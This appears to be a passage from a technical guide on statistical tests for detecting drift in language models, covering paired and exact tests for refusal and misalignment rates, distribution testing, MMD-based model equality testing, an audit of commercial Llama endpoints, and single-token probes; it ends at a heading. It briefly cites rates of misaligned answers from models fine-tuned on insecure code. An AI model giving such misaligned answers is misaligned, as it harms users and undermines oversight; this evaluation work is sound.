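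Kübler and colleagues also ran the same command twice at temperature zero, and on 1.3% of questions one run was right and the other wrong. Software or hardware changes that in theory leave the model's function untouched raised this to as much as 2.8%. The cause is rounding error, which can alter one token and so change the rest of the answer. The test flagged none of these variants, because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

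Disagreement alone is therefore poor evidence that a rate has moved. The variant that lost 0.79 points disagreed with the original on 9.0% of questions, but another 8-bit variant disagreed on 8.7% and was no less accurate. Kübler and colleagues conclude that testers should look at the direction of the disagreements, because the number of disagreements has no natural "no change" value. This is right for average accuracy, but McNemar's test can't detect changes that cancel out. If a model stops refusing 5% of the prompts and starts refusing a different 5%, b and c are about equal at every sample size. A tester who cares about such swaps can run the reference model twice and use the disagreement between those runs as the baseline.

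Pairing is valid only if both models face the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one system received a modified copy of a code repository and the other received the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed, even though their labels matched. For chat models, a different system prompt or set of tools causes the same problem, unless the tester wants to measure the effect of that difference. Testers also have to keep each model's outcome for every prompt, because nobody can reconstruct the disagreements from the two refusal rates alone.

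### Minimum detectable drift in a paired design

Write ψ (psi) for the disagreement rate, the share of prompts on which the models differ. When the drift is small, the variance of the difference between the two refusal rates is about ψ/n. The smallest drift that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects with 80% power is then

minimum detectable drift = 2.80 √(ψ/n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) applies this formula to methods that choose which frames of a long video a model sees before it answers a question. Two of the methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so ψ is 0.175 and the minimum detectable difference is 8.3 percentage points. According to Lin, papers on frame selection usually report gains of one to five points, which are too small to detect reliably with 200 questions.

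Lin also found that one selection method beat evenly spaced frames by 3.5 points on the first 200 questions, but by only 1.2 points on the full set of 900. In 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full set, the method did worse than evenly spaced frames 35.8% of the time, and the difference was significant only 2.8% of the time. The full-set difference was not significant either, so the true effect may be close to zero. Still, the exercise shows that a non-significant result from 200 questions is weak evidence about whether anything has changed.

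For refusals, the formula gives n = 7.85ψ/(q − p)². If the two models refuse 5% and 10% of prompts, and their refusals are unrelated from prompt to prompt, the disagreement rate ψ is 14%. The tester then needs about 440 prompts, so pairing doesn't reduce the sample size. If the models disagree on only 8% of prompts, the tester needs about 251. Disagreement is lowest, at 5%, when the changed model refuses everything the reference model refused and another 5% of prompts. In that case, about 157 prompts are enough.

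The saving depends on whether refusals vary between prompts or between runs on the same prompt. Suppose the reference model has a 5% chance of refusing every prompt. Two runs will then differ on 9.5% of prompts, the same as two independent samples. If it instead always refuses the same 5% of prompts and always answers the others, two runs will never differ. Most models are probably somewhere in between, and running the reference model twice on the planned prompts gives a rough estimate of how often its runs differ. The tester should plan for a somewhat higher rate, since a changed model's responses will usually differ from the reference model's more often than two reference runs differ from each other.

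| Design for 5% against 10%, two-sided 5% level, 80% power | Reference responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate known exactly | none | 185 |
| Large stored reference sample | 1,000 | 250 |
| Same prompts, 8% disagreement | 251 | 251 |
| Two independent samples | 435 | 435 |

The formula fails when there are very few disagreements. Lin's smallest disagreement rate is 5 questions out of 200, or 2.5%, for which the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 3.1 points. That is impossible, because two systems can't differ by more than their disagreement rate. Even if all five disagreements went the same way, the exact two-sided p-value would be 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The formula gives a possible answer only when nψ, the expected number of disagreements, is at least 7.85, so a tester should plan for eight or more.

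With enough prompts, pairing can detect very small drifts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied McNemar's test to pairs of inputs given to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The inputs were 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's stated religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, with a p-value below one in a million. These two figures imply that the decision differed for about 14% of the applications. At that rate, 2,500 pairs are enough to detect a difference of about 2.1 points in a single test at the 5% level.

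Kübler and colleagues also report that they can confidently attribute an even smaller drop, of 0.3 points, to real degradation, based on a variant of Llama 3.3 70B and 20,282 questions. The evidence is weaker than for the 0.79-point drop. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and counted the model as degraded if any of the three was below 0.05. As they note, this rule only guarantees a false alarm rate below 15%. To guarantee a rate below 5%, at least one p-value would have to be below 0.017, and none was. With the 4.2% disagreement they observed, a single one-sided test would detect a true drop of 0.3 points only about two-thirds of the time.

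A tester can save money by leaving out prompts on which the models are unlikely to disagree. Kübler and colleagues ran the reference model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions included 86% of the disagreements for one compressed model and 89% for another. This method works well for small numerical errors, which mostly affect borderline answers. It is riskier for safety testing, because it would remove a dangerous request that the reference model refuses ten times out of ten, and refusal may matter most on such requests.

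### Rare behaviours

Some of the behaviours that most worry evaluators are much rarer than refusals. Kaplan imagines a study in which a model's misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning, and asks whether the change is real. Detecting a change of this size with 80% power takes about 4,050 responses per model, according to the two-sample formula. Those samples would contain about 16 and 36 misaligned answers on average. With 500 responses per model, the averages would be 2 and 4.5, which are far too few to distinguish the two rates.

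Kaplan also cites measured rates from a study by Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% for the same models before fine-tuning. For this nearly tenfold increase, the formula gives about 1,575 responses per model. But a sample of that size would contain only 1.1 misaligned answers from the reference model on average. The count would usually be zero, one or two, and its distribution is too far from normal to justify using the formula.

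Using the same prompts helps less when the behaviour is this rare. The disagreement rate can't be lower than 0.61 points, the difference between the two rates, or much higher than 0.75%, their sum. Pairing can therefore reduce the sample of 1,575 by at most 18%, compared with almost two thirds in the refusal example.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested the normal approximation on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy at random between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, intervals for the difference between two models also contained the true difference less often than stated, whether the samples were independent or paired.

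The problem is worse for rare behaviours than an average over all accuracies suggests. Under the binomial distribution, with 100 responses, the usual interval contains a true rate of 5% about 88% of the time, but a true rate of 1% only 63% of the time. The main reason is that, at a true rate of 1%, 37% of samples contain no events. The estimated rate and its standard error are then zero, so the interval is a single point. For rare behaviours, the number of events therefore matters more than the number of responses. In the insecure-code example, 1,575 responses from the reference model give less information about a rare rate than 100 responses give about a rate of 50%.

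For a single model's rate, the paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For comparing two models, it recommends Bayesian intervals. The main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally performed at least as well as the normal-approximation intervals.

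### Redoing the calculation with an exact test

Fisher's exact test avoids the normal approximation. It takes the total number of events in the two samples as fixed and calculates how likely each split between the models would be if they had the same rate. Under that assumption, when the samples are large and equal in size and events are rare, each event is about equally likely to come from either model. The calculation is then almost the same as the coin-tossing one in McNemar's exact test, with events in place of disagreements.

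If the reference model gives no misaligned answers, the changed model must give at least six for a two-sided result at the 5% level. Six coin tosses all land the same way with probability 3.1%, and five do with probability 6.25%. A tester who sees five or fewer misaligned answers in total therefore can't report drift, whichever model gave them and however many responses were sampled from each. The table compares this test with the normal one.

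| Events in the model with fewer | Events needed in the other model, exact test | Events needed, normal test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |

The normal test treats four events against none as significant, although four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

The power of the exact test is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs of counts that meet these thresholds. For rates of 0.07% and 0.68%, the power reaches 80% at about 1,620 responses per model. If the reference rate of 0.07% were known exactly, a two-sided test would need about 630 responses from the changed model.

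The normal formula's 1,575 is only 3% lower, but this is a coincidence. The formula assumes a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons, while the exact test with 1,620 responses gives fewer than one in a thousand if both models have a rate of 0.07%. The normal test doesn't match the formula's assumptions either, though in this example the formula errs on the safe side. With 1,575 responses per model, the normal test has 86% power and a 1.7% false alarm rate.

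With samples of unequal size, the normal test can give too many false alarms. Suppose a very large stored sample puts the reference rate at 0.07%, and the tester collects 200 new responses. A single misaligned answer gives a rate of 0.5%, which is a significant rise under the normal test. But an unchanged model gives at least one misaligned answer in 200 about 13% of the time, so false alarms are more than twice as frequent as intended.

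Exact tests are conservative because counts are whole numbers. With eight events in total, an eight-to-nothing split has a two-sided p-value of 0.8%, and the next most extreme split, seven to one, has a p-value of 7%. A tester who would accept 5% false alarms therefore gets 0.8%. When events are so rare that an unchanged pair of models seldom produces six in total, the false alarm rate falls almost to zero. Simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* show that intervals based on Fisher's test are also wider than they need to be, especially in small samples.

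The cost is smaller when events are common. A standard correction for discreteness multiplies the normal sample size n by

¼ (1 + √(1 + 4/(n(q − p))))²

This raises the requirement for 5% against 10% from 435 to about 474 responses per model, and for 0.4% against 0.9% from about 4,050 to about 4,450. For 0.07% against 0.68%, it gives about 1,890, well above the 1,620 from the full calculation. The full calculation is better when testers expect only a handful of events, and it takes a computer less than a second.

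### After zero events

In 1,620 responses, a reference model with a true rate of 0.07% has about a 32% chance of giving no misaligned answers, so a count of zero does not show that the model never gives them. If the true rate is p, the probability of zero events in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit for the rate after zero events is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Zero events in 300 responses are consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and zero in 1,620 with a rate of up to 0.19%.

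The 3/n limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n with the exact method and about 3.8/n with the Wilson method. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives a one-sided limit of almost exactly 3/n.

A tester can also use the rule to plan the sample size. A 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once takes about 3/p responses, which is about 440 for a rate of 0.68% and about 4,280 for 0.07%. Seeing the behaviour once doesn't show that anything has changed. If both models give zero events in 1,000 responses each, each rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The changed model's rate could then have risen from 0.07% to 0.28%, a fourfold increase that the test would have had almost no chance of detecting.

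Grading errors matter more for rare behaviours than for common ones. Suppose the grader catches every misaligned answer but also wrongly marks 0.5% of ordinary answers as misaligned. The measured rates become about 0.57% and 1.18% instead of 0.07% and 0.68%, and the required sample rises from about 1,575 to about 3,700 per model. Most of the reference model's answers marked as misaligned are then grading errors. A larger sample can compensate for these errors as long as the grader makes the same ones for both models. If an update to the grader raises its error rate from 0.5% to 1% between the two measurements, the comparison will show a rise in misalignment that didn't happen, and a larger sample will make that false result look more certain.

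## Whole completions and an unknown change

A tester who suspects a change but doesn't know which behaviour to count can compare whole completions, the full texts that the two models return. No feasible number of completions is enough to detect every possible change. But Gao and colleagues detected many common changes with 250 completions from each model, using a test that ignores most ways two sets of texts can differ.

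### The worst case over k possible outputs

Distribution testing, a branch of computer science and statistics, studies this problem without assuming anything about how the model changed. Suppose there are k possible outputs, and the tester wants to detect any changed model Q whose total variation distance from the reference model is at least ε. The test has to work even for the Q that is hardest to detect.

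A tester who knows P needs on the order of √k/ε² responses. Paninski proved this in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* for a P that gives all k outputs the same probability. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) notes that Goldreich reduced every other known P to this case, losing a constant factor. If the tester has to sample P as well, the order becomes the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε², which Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*.

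The table gives the values of these expressions for ε = 0.1, with every unknown constant set to 1. The last row is for a tester who first estimates the probability of every output.

| Task | Order | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, P known | √k/ε² | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Test, P sampled | larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| Estimate the whole distribution | k/ε² | 1 million | 100 million |

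Testing therefore takes far fewer responses than estimating, but the constants could change these numbers a great deal. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that 8 million responses are enough for a 75% chance of a correct answer when k = 10,000 and P is known and uniform. Paninski's proof implies that any test with 5% false alarms and 80% power against every drift of this size needs at least about 2,700 responses, or about 27,000 for k = 1,000,000.

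### Where the square root comes from

The test behind these results counts repeats, or collisions. Two independent responses from the same model are identical with probability Σ P(x)². If all k outputs are equally likely, this equals 1/k, its smallest possible value, so any drift away from equal probabilities makes repeats more common. A sample of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so repeats start to appear when n is around √k. For the same reason, a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday.

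A drift that is hard to detect makes half of the outputs 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely. Its total variation is 0.1, and it raises the probability of a repeat from 1/k to 1.04/k. If the tester expects c repeats, the count varies by about √c by chance. Detecting a 4% rise with 5% false alarms and 80% power requires 0.04c to be about 2.49√c, so c must be about 3,900. With 10,000 possible outputs, that takes 39 million pairs of responses, which requires about 8,800 responses. With a million possible outputs, it requires about 88,000. The plain formula √k/ε² is therefore only slightly too high for this drift.

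A tester who knew which half of the outputs had become more likely would need 153 responses for any k, because the share of responses in that half rises from 50% to 60%. Without that knowledge, the test needs 58 times as many responses with 10,000 possible outputs and 577 times as many with a million.

Detecting a change takes more samples if P is unknown. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes a hard case in which both models give the same probabilities to a group of common outputs and may differ only on the rare ones. Suppose k^(2/3) common outputs make up half of all responses. The number of repeats among them is proportional to n²/k^(2/3), so its chance variation is proportional to n/k^(1/3). The number of repeats among the rare outputs is proportional to n²/k, which is larger than that variation only when n is greater than about k^(2/3). A tester who knows P can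 ignore the common outputs, but one who has to sample P can't yet tell which outputs are common.

Chan and colleagues' test handles both kinds of output. Let X and Y be the numbers of times that an output appears in the two samples. The test statistic, summed over all outputs that appear, is

Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

An output that appears only once adds nothing to Z. One that appears twice in the same sample adds 1, and one that appears once in each sample subtracts 1. If no output appears more than twice, Z is the number of repeats within the samples minus the number between them. Z averages zero if the models are the same. But if every response is unique, Z is zero whether or not the models differ.

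### Error exponents when outputs rarely repeat

*Generalized Error Exponents For Small Sample Universal Hypothesis Testing* (Huang and Meyn, 2012) shows that error rates do not fall exponentially in n when the number of responses, n, is far smaller than the number of possible outputs, k. For a uniform P, the best achievable error rate in this case falls roughly as e^(−Jn²/k), where J depends on ε. The error rate depends on n²/k because the expected number of repeated outputs depends on n²/k.

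For ε = 0.1, their formulas give J ≈ 0.0001. With a million outputs and both error rates at 5%, the exponent alone gives about 175,000 responses, while the normal approximation to the number of repeats gives about 116,000. The exponent alone therefore overestimates the sample size by a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.2 for the Chernoff exponent with two known distributions and small drifts. Both estimates omit the same correction, but it affects the sample size less here because the error depends on n², which reduces the factor from 2.2 to its square root, about 1.5.

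Stricter error rates also require relatively few extra samples, for the same reason. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives a bound for the case where both models are sampled. If δ is the permitted error rate, the bound's √k term grows with the square root of ln(1/δ), and its k^(2/3) term grows with the cube root of ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million therefore multiplies the √k term by about 2.1 and the k^(2/3) term by about 1.7.

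At very strict error rates, the choice of test matters too. Huang and Meyn prove that counting the outputs that appear exactly once gives the best exponent, whereas Pearson's chi-squared test has an exponent of zero on this scale. When P is uniform, Pearson's statistic depends only on the number of repeated pairs. A single output that happens to appear many times adds many pairs, which makes extreme false alarms more likely.

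None of this makes it feasible to test whole completions. Llama 3, one of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With 25 prompts and completions of 50 tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and √k/ε² is more than 10¹³⁰. A model almost never produces most of these, so the count exaggerates the difficulty. But long completions seldom repeat exactly, so a practical test has to find similarities between texts that are not identical.

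### Measuring similarity token by token

Gao and colleagues call their approach Model Equality Testing. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a similarity score for two texts, called a kernel. If p and p′ are independent responses from the reference model, q and q′ are independent responses from the changed model, and s is the similarity score, then

MMD = E[s(p, p′)] + E[s(q, q′)] − 2E[s(p, q)]

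where E is the average over random draws. The MMD is zero if the models are the same, and it is positive if responses tend to resemble others from the same model more than they resemble responses from the other model. The tester estimates each term by averaging over pairs of sampled responses, and the score counts only pairs that answer the same prompt.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If s is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the test again counts exact repeats and, given enough samples, will detect any drift. The Hamming kernel instead counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, after padding the shorter one. Two completions that match at 20 of 50 positions get a score of 20.

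Suppose the first token is "The" 60% of the time and "In" 40% of the time under the reference model, and 50% each under the changed model. Two reference responses match at this position with probability 0.52, two changed responses with probability 0.50, and one response from each model with probability 0.50. The position contributes 0.52 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.02 to the MMD, which equals the sum of the squared differences in the two token probabilities, 0.1² + 0.1². The same is true at every position, so the Hamming MMD adds up the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position.

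The Hamming MMD ignores which tokens occur together at different positions. Imagine a model that reviews medicines and gives two-word verdicts. The reference model answers "safe, recommended" half the time and "dangerous, avoid" the other half. The changed model answers "safe, avoid" half the time and "dangerous, recommended" the other half. The two models never give the same answer, so their total variation is 1, but each word appears in each position as often as before. The Hamming MMD is therefore zero, and the test cannot detect this change at any sample size.

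### Setting the threshold by shuffling

The estimated MMD is rarely zero, even when nothing has changed, so the tester needs to know how large it can become by chance. A permutation test estimates this from the samples. The tester pools the 500 completions, randomly relabels 250 as coming from the reference model and the rest as coming from the changed model, and recalculates the MMD. After many shuffles, the p-value is the proportion of recalculated values at least as large as the original.

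This works because the labels are arbitrary if both models have the same output distribution, so the test requires no assumption about what the texts look like. To guarantee the false alarm rate exactly, the tester should include the original labelling among the shuffles. With B random shuffles, the p-value is then at least 1/(B + 1), so a test at the 1% level needs at least 99 shuffles. Small samples also limit how low the p-value can go. Three responses from each model allow 20 labellings, and swapping the two models' labels leaves the MMD unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With four responses from each, it is 2.9%.

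For their main results, Gao and colleagues instead drew both samples from the reference model 1,000 times and recorded the MMD each time. This needs many more reference responses than the 250 in the test itself, and they had stored 15,000 completions per prompt. An auditor whose reference is last month's API can't do this. But when Gao and colleagues repeated the experiments on two of the models with 100 permutations, the power was similar.

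### What 250 completions detected

The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Gao and colleagues sampled 250 completions of up to 50 tokens from each model, an average of ten per prompt. The reference models stored their weights at full 32-bit precision. The changed versions used 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, which shifts the token probabilities so that the provider can later recognise the text. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%.

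The results behind this median vary widely. The table gives the power for three of the changes, averaged over ten sets of prompts, along with the measured false alarm rate.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
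| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma 2 with 8-bit weights, the test reported drift no more often than for an unchanged model. It was also weak against 16-bit weights, where larger samples helped only slowly. Other tests that Gao and colleagues tried were worse at detecting everything else, but could reach full power against the 16-bit change with enough samples. The change from 32 to 16 bits therefore seems to affect the text in ways that the Hamming kernel barely measures. Testing single tokens chosen for their sensitivity can be a more efficient way to detect such small changes.

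Larger changes were easier to detect. The test nearly always detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5. It also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not.

The exact-match kernel had almost no power on the same Wikipedia prompts, detecting each change about 5% of the time. On prompts that asked for computer code, it detected 4-bit weights 77% of the time. Code has fewer plausible continuations, which probably makes exact repeats more common. Gao and colleagues also tried a statistic of the same form as Chan and colleagues' Z. Its power rose slightly as completions grew from one token to five, then fell sharply for longer completions, as expected from the argument about repeats.

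The prompts can matter as much as the sample size. For Llama 3 8B, the test with 25 English passages detected 4-bit weights 49% of the time and 8-bit weights 11% of the time. With 25 French or Spanish passages, it detected both every time. Extra reference responses helped only slightly when the number of responses from the changed model stayed at 250.

The figures in the table also depend on the tester seeing the tokens. Many APIs return only text, so the tester has to compare characters. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters instead of tokens lowered the power to detect 8-bit weights from 79% to 30%. One likely reason is that one longer word shifts every later character. With 1,250 completions from each model, the power rose to 96%, so a tester without access to tokens can compensate by collecting more text.

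### Why so few can be enough

A simplified calculation shows how 250 responses can succeed when the worst-case theory asks for an impossible number. A kernel turns each text into a list of features and compares the models' average features. Suppose there are r independent, equally variable features, and that the distance between the two averages is d standard deviations. When r is large and the drift is small, each model has to supply about

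n = 7√r / d²

responses for 5% false alarms and 80% power. The number 7 is the usual 2.49 multiplied by √8, which comes from the chance variation in the estimated MMD.

With the exact-match kernel, every possible output is a feature. If all outputs are equally likely, r is essentially k and d is twice the total variation, so the formula again gives a sample size proportional to √k/ε². The Hamming kernel has far fewer features. Suppose each of the 50 positions is an independent choice between two equally likely tokens, and the changed model chooses the first token 57% of the time. Then r is 50 and d² is about 1, so the formula gives a sample size of about 50 responses from each model to a single prompt.

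In this example there are 2⁵⁰ possible texts, or about 10¹⁵, and the total variation between the two models is 0.38. The worst-case formula for a known P gives more than 200 million responses, while a tester who knew exactly how the token probabilities had changed would need only about seven. The number needed for the Hamming test is much closer to seven because this drift consists of small shifts in token frequencies, which the kernel adds up. If the change were instead in which tokens tend to occur together, the test would detect it with the same 50 responses no more often than it raises a false alarm.

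Each prompt added to the test adds features. If the drift is equally large on all m prompts, the total number of responses needed grows with √m. With 25 prompts, the test needs about 250 responses from each model, or ten per prompt. If the number per prompt stays at ten, the total collected grows with m, which is faster than the number needed, so adding prompts should increase the test's power. Gao and colleagues found that power did increase, for sets of up to 100 prompts.

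Real tokens are not independent, because one different word early in a completion can change everything after it. The calculation therefore explains the scale of the result but can't predict the power for a particular model. It also assumes that the tester sends each prompt equally often. Gao and colleagues drew prompts at random, so a prompt could come up more often in one sample than in the other, which added avoidable noise. A tester who fixes the number of responses per prompt should shuffle labels only within each prompt.

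### The audit of summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models. They flagged 11: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Providers may have changed these services in the more than two years since.

Each test used an average of ten responses per prompt, compared characters and allowed a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers ran the test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests detected drift. For a set of 25 prompts, each test used 250 responses from the provider, so judging an endpoint took up to 2,500. A single test on the Wikipedia prompts cost 14 cents at the most expensive endpoint.

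Because many providers run models with 16-bit weights, the audit accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as unchanged and reported drift only when the responses differed significantly from both. This kept the false alarm rate within 1% for providers that served either version, though an honest provider could still fail the test if its outputs varied in other ways. Accepting both versions also reduced the test's power to detect real changes. The audit detected 4-bit weights in all four models every time, but it detected 8-bit weights in only 12% of tests for Llama 3.1 8B and almost none for Llama 3 8B. The 20 endpoints that passed could therefore include some with 8-bit weights.

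A flagged endpoint was not necessarily worse. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B failed every test on coding prompts, but it solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for the full-precision model. Perplexity's version solved 6%. The accepted 16-bit version solved only 39%, a surprisingly large drop for a change in precision, though it comes from only 20 problems. An endpoint with the same drop would have passed the audit, so a tester who cares about accuracy still has to measure it separately.

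### Word counts and sentiment

Another way to avoid comparing whole texts is to reduce each one to a single number. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used word counts, sentiment scores and other linguistic features, and compared the two models on each feature with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For word counts, the test finds the largest gap between the models in the share of texts at or below any given length. With n texts from each model, a gap of more than about 1.36√(2/n) is significant at the 5% level.

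They mixed texts from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared collections in which the successor's share differed by a few percentage points. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count detected a three-point difference 97% of the time but never a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts in each, it detected a two-point difference 84% of the time but never a one-point difference.

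These samples are much larger than 250 because the drift is much smaller. The successor's texts were about 2.7 times as long on average, and the results imply that the largest gap between the two models' word-count distributions was about 0.65. Detecting a complete switch from one model to the other would take only about 15 texts from each. If the successor writes 3% more of the texts, the gap shrinks to about 0.02, and the required sample grows by a factor of about 1,100. Word counts could not reveal an update that left the length of answers unchanged, however large the sample.

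The reported detection rates are probably too high, because the two collections in each comparison seem to have shared most of their texts, although Dima and colleagues describe them as independent. In a similar test of how predictable the texts were to an older model, GPT-2, two collections of 22,000 texts with a one-point difference had a gap of only 0.003. Independent samples from an unchanged model would come that close less than one time in a thousand. Sharing texts removes most of the chance variation between collections, which would also explain why detection drops abruptly from nearly 100% to zero. A rough calculation suggests that a test on independent collections of 11,000 texts would have about 60% power to detect a three-point difference.

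Detection depended heavily on the feature tested. With 11,000 texts, tests of the scores for analytical language and social status missed even a ten-point difference every time. A tester who doesn't know which feature to choose can test them all and divide the 5% limit by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). This combined test always detected a four-point difference, so it was only slightly less sensitive than word count alone. Dividing the limit reduces sensitivity only a little when one feature changes a lot, but testing every feature doesn't help when none of them changes.

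A second experiment tested for a hidden change to the system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews with its normal instructions. They then added a line telling it to ignore the statement that it was the saddest model ever or, in another version, the happiest. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the "saddest" line and to 0.48 with the "happiest" line. Both changes were highly significant, and their p-values imply that about 300 reviews per version would have given 80% power. The test detected both changes, but an auditor who inferred the instruction from the direction of the change would have been wrong about the "happiest" line, because it also lowered sentiment.

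### Similarity of meaning

Rauba and colleagues, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare responses by meaning. A separate model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The tester measures the similarity between pairs of reference responses and between reference and changed responses, then tests whether the two sets of similarities have the same distribution. A paraphrase should have little effect on these similarities, even if it would alter almost every position under the Hamming kernel.

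The number of similarities can make the sample seem larger than it is. Twenty responses from each model produce 190 pairs within the reference sample and 400 pairs between the samples, but these all come from only 40 independent responses. One unusual response from the changed model affects 20 of the 400 pairs. A permutation test therefore has to shuffle the responses and recalculate the similarities. Shuffling the similarities would treat those 20 pairs as separate evidence and could produce too many false alarms.

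The sample size depends on how much the embeddings vary and how far their average moves. If they vary equally in 20 independent directions and the average moves by one standard deviation, an MMD test on the embeddings needs about 40 responses from each model to the same prompt. If the average moves by half a standard deviation, the test needs about 160 from each. But embeddings can place "safe to take with alcohol" and "not safe to take with alcohol" close together, since the two phrases share a topic and nearly all their words. A change that matters a lot to users may then move the average very little, and counting the wrong answers directly would work better.

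## Single-token probes chosen for their sensitivity

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed at all can choose prompts for that purpose. On the most sensitive prompts, two first words are almost equally likely, so a very small change in the weights is enough to decide which one the model produces. With 15 one-token replies to such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. On an ordinary prompt, a small change can take hundreds of thousands of replies to detect, even with the best possible test.

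### Ties and temperature

To choose a token, a model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature T, the probability of a token with logit z is proportional to e^(z/T). Near temperature zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit. But if two tokens tie for the highest logit, the model picks each half the time, however low the temperature. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt with such a tie a border input.

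Suppose two tokens are tied for the highest logit, and a change in the weights opens a gap of 0.01 between them. At a temperature of T = 1, the probability of the favoured token rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is very hard to detect. At T = 0.01, it rises to 73%. The table gives the number of replies the Neyman-Pearson test needs for 5% false alarms and 80% power, using the small-drift approximation and assuming the tester knows P exactly.

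| Temperature | Two tokens tied | Top token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247,000 | 314,000 |
| 0.5 | 61,800 | 147,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,470 | 13.6 million |
| 0.01 | 25 | more than 10⁴⁰ |

Without a tie, lowering the temperature helps at first because it magnifies differences between logits. Below a certain point, the second token almost never appears, so the replies carry hardly any information about its logit. At a temperature of 0.1, the untied prompt needs about 5,500 times as many replies as the tied one. A better test can't reduce this difference, because both columns already assume the best possible test.

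### One signal-to-noise ratio

Chauvin and colleagues explain this pattern with local asymptotic normality, a standard framework in which the change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows, so that detection stays difficult but possible. In this limit, the log-likelihood ratio has a normal distribution. If the weights move a distance ε in a given direction, the miss rate of the best test approaches

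Φ(z_α − √n × ε × SNR)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio. Solving for the sample size gives n = (z_α + z_β)²/(ε² × SNR²). This is the earlier small-drift formula for two known distributions, with ε² × SNR² in place of 2D.

What the paper adds is a formula for the ratio in terms of a language model's logits. In simplified notation, it is

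SNR² = Var(v) / T²

where v is the rate at which a token's logit changes as the weights move, and Var(v) is the variance of v over tokens drawn from the model's output at temperature T. Only differences between tokens matter, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio goes either to zero or to infinity. If one token leads by a gap Δ, Var(v) shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ/T), which is faster than T², so the ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the lead, Var(v) approaches a positive value, and dividing by T² sends the ratio to infinity, unless the change moves all the tied logits equally. A random change in the weights has probability zero of doing that.

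The formula can't give a sample size at temperature zero, and even at 0.001 it gives only a quarter of a reply for the tied prompt in the table. In this extreme case, the tester has to calculate the error rates for small samples directly. An unchanged model has a 1 in 32 chance of giving the token the change favours five times in a row, so a tester who knows which token that is needs five replies to keep false alarms below 5%. A tester who doesn't know needs six.

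### Finding the ties

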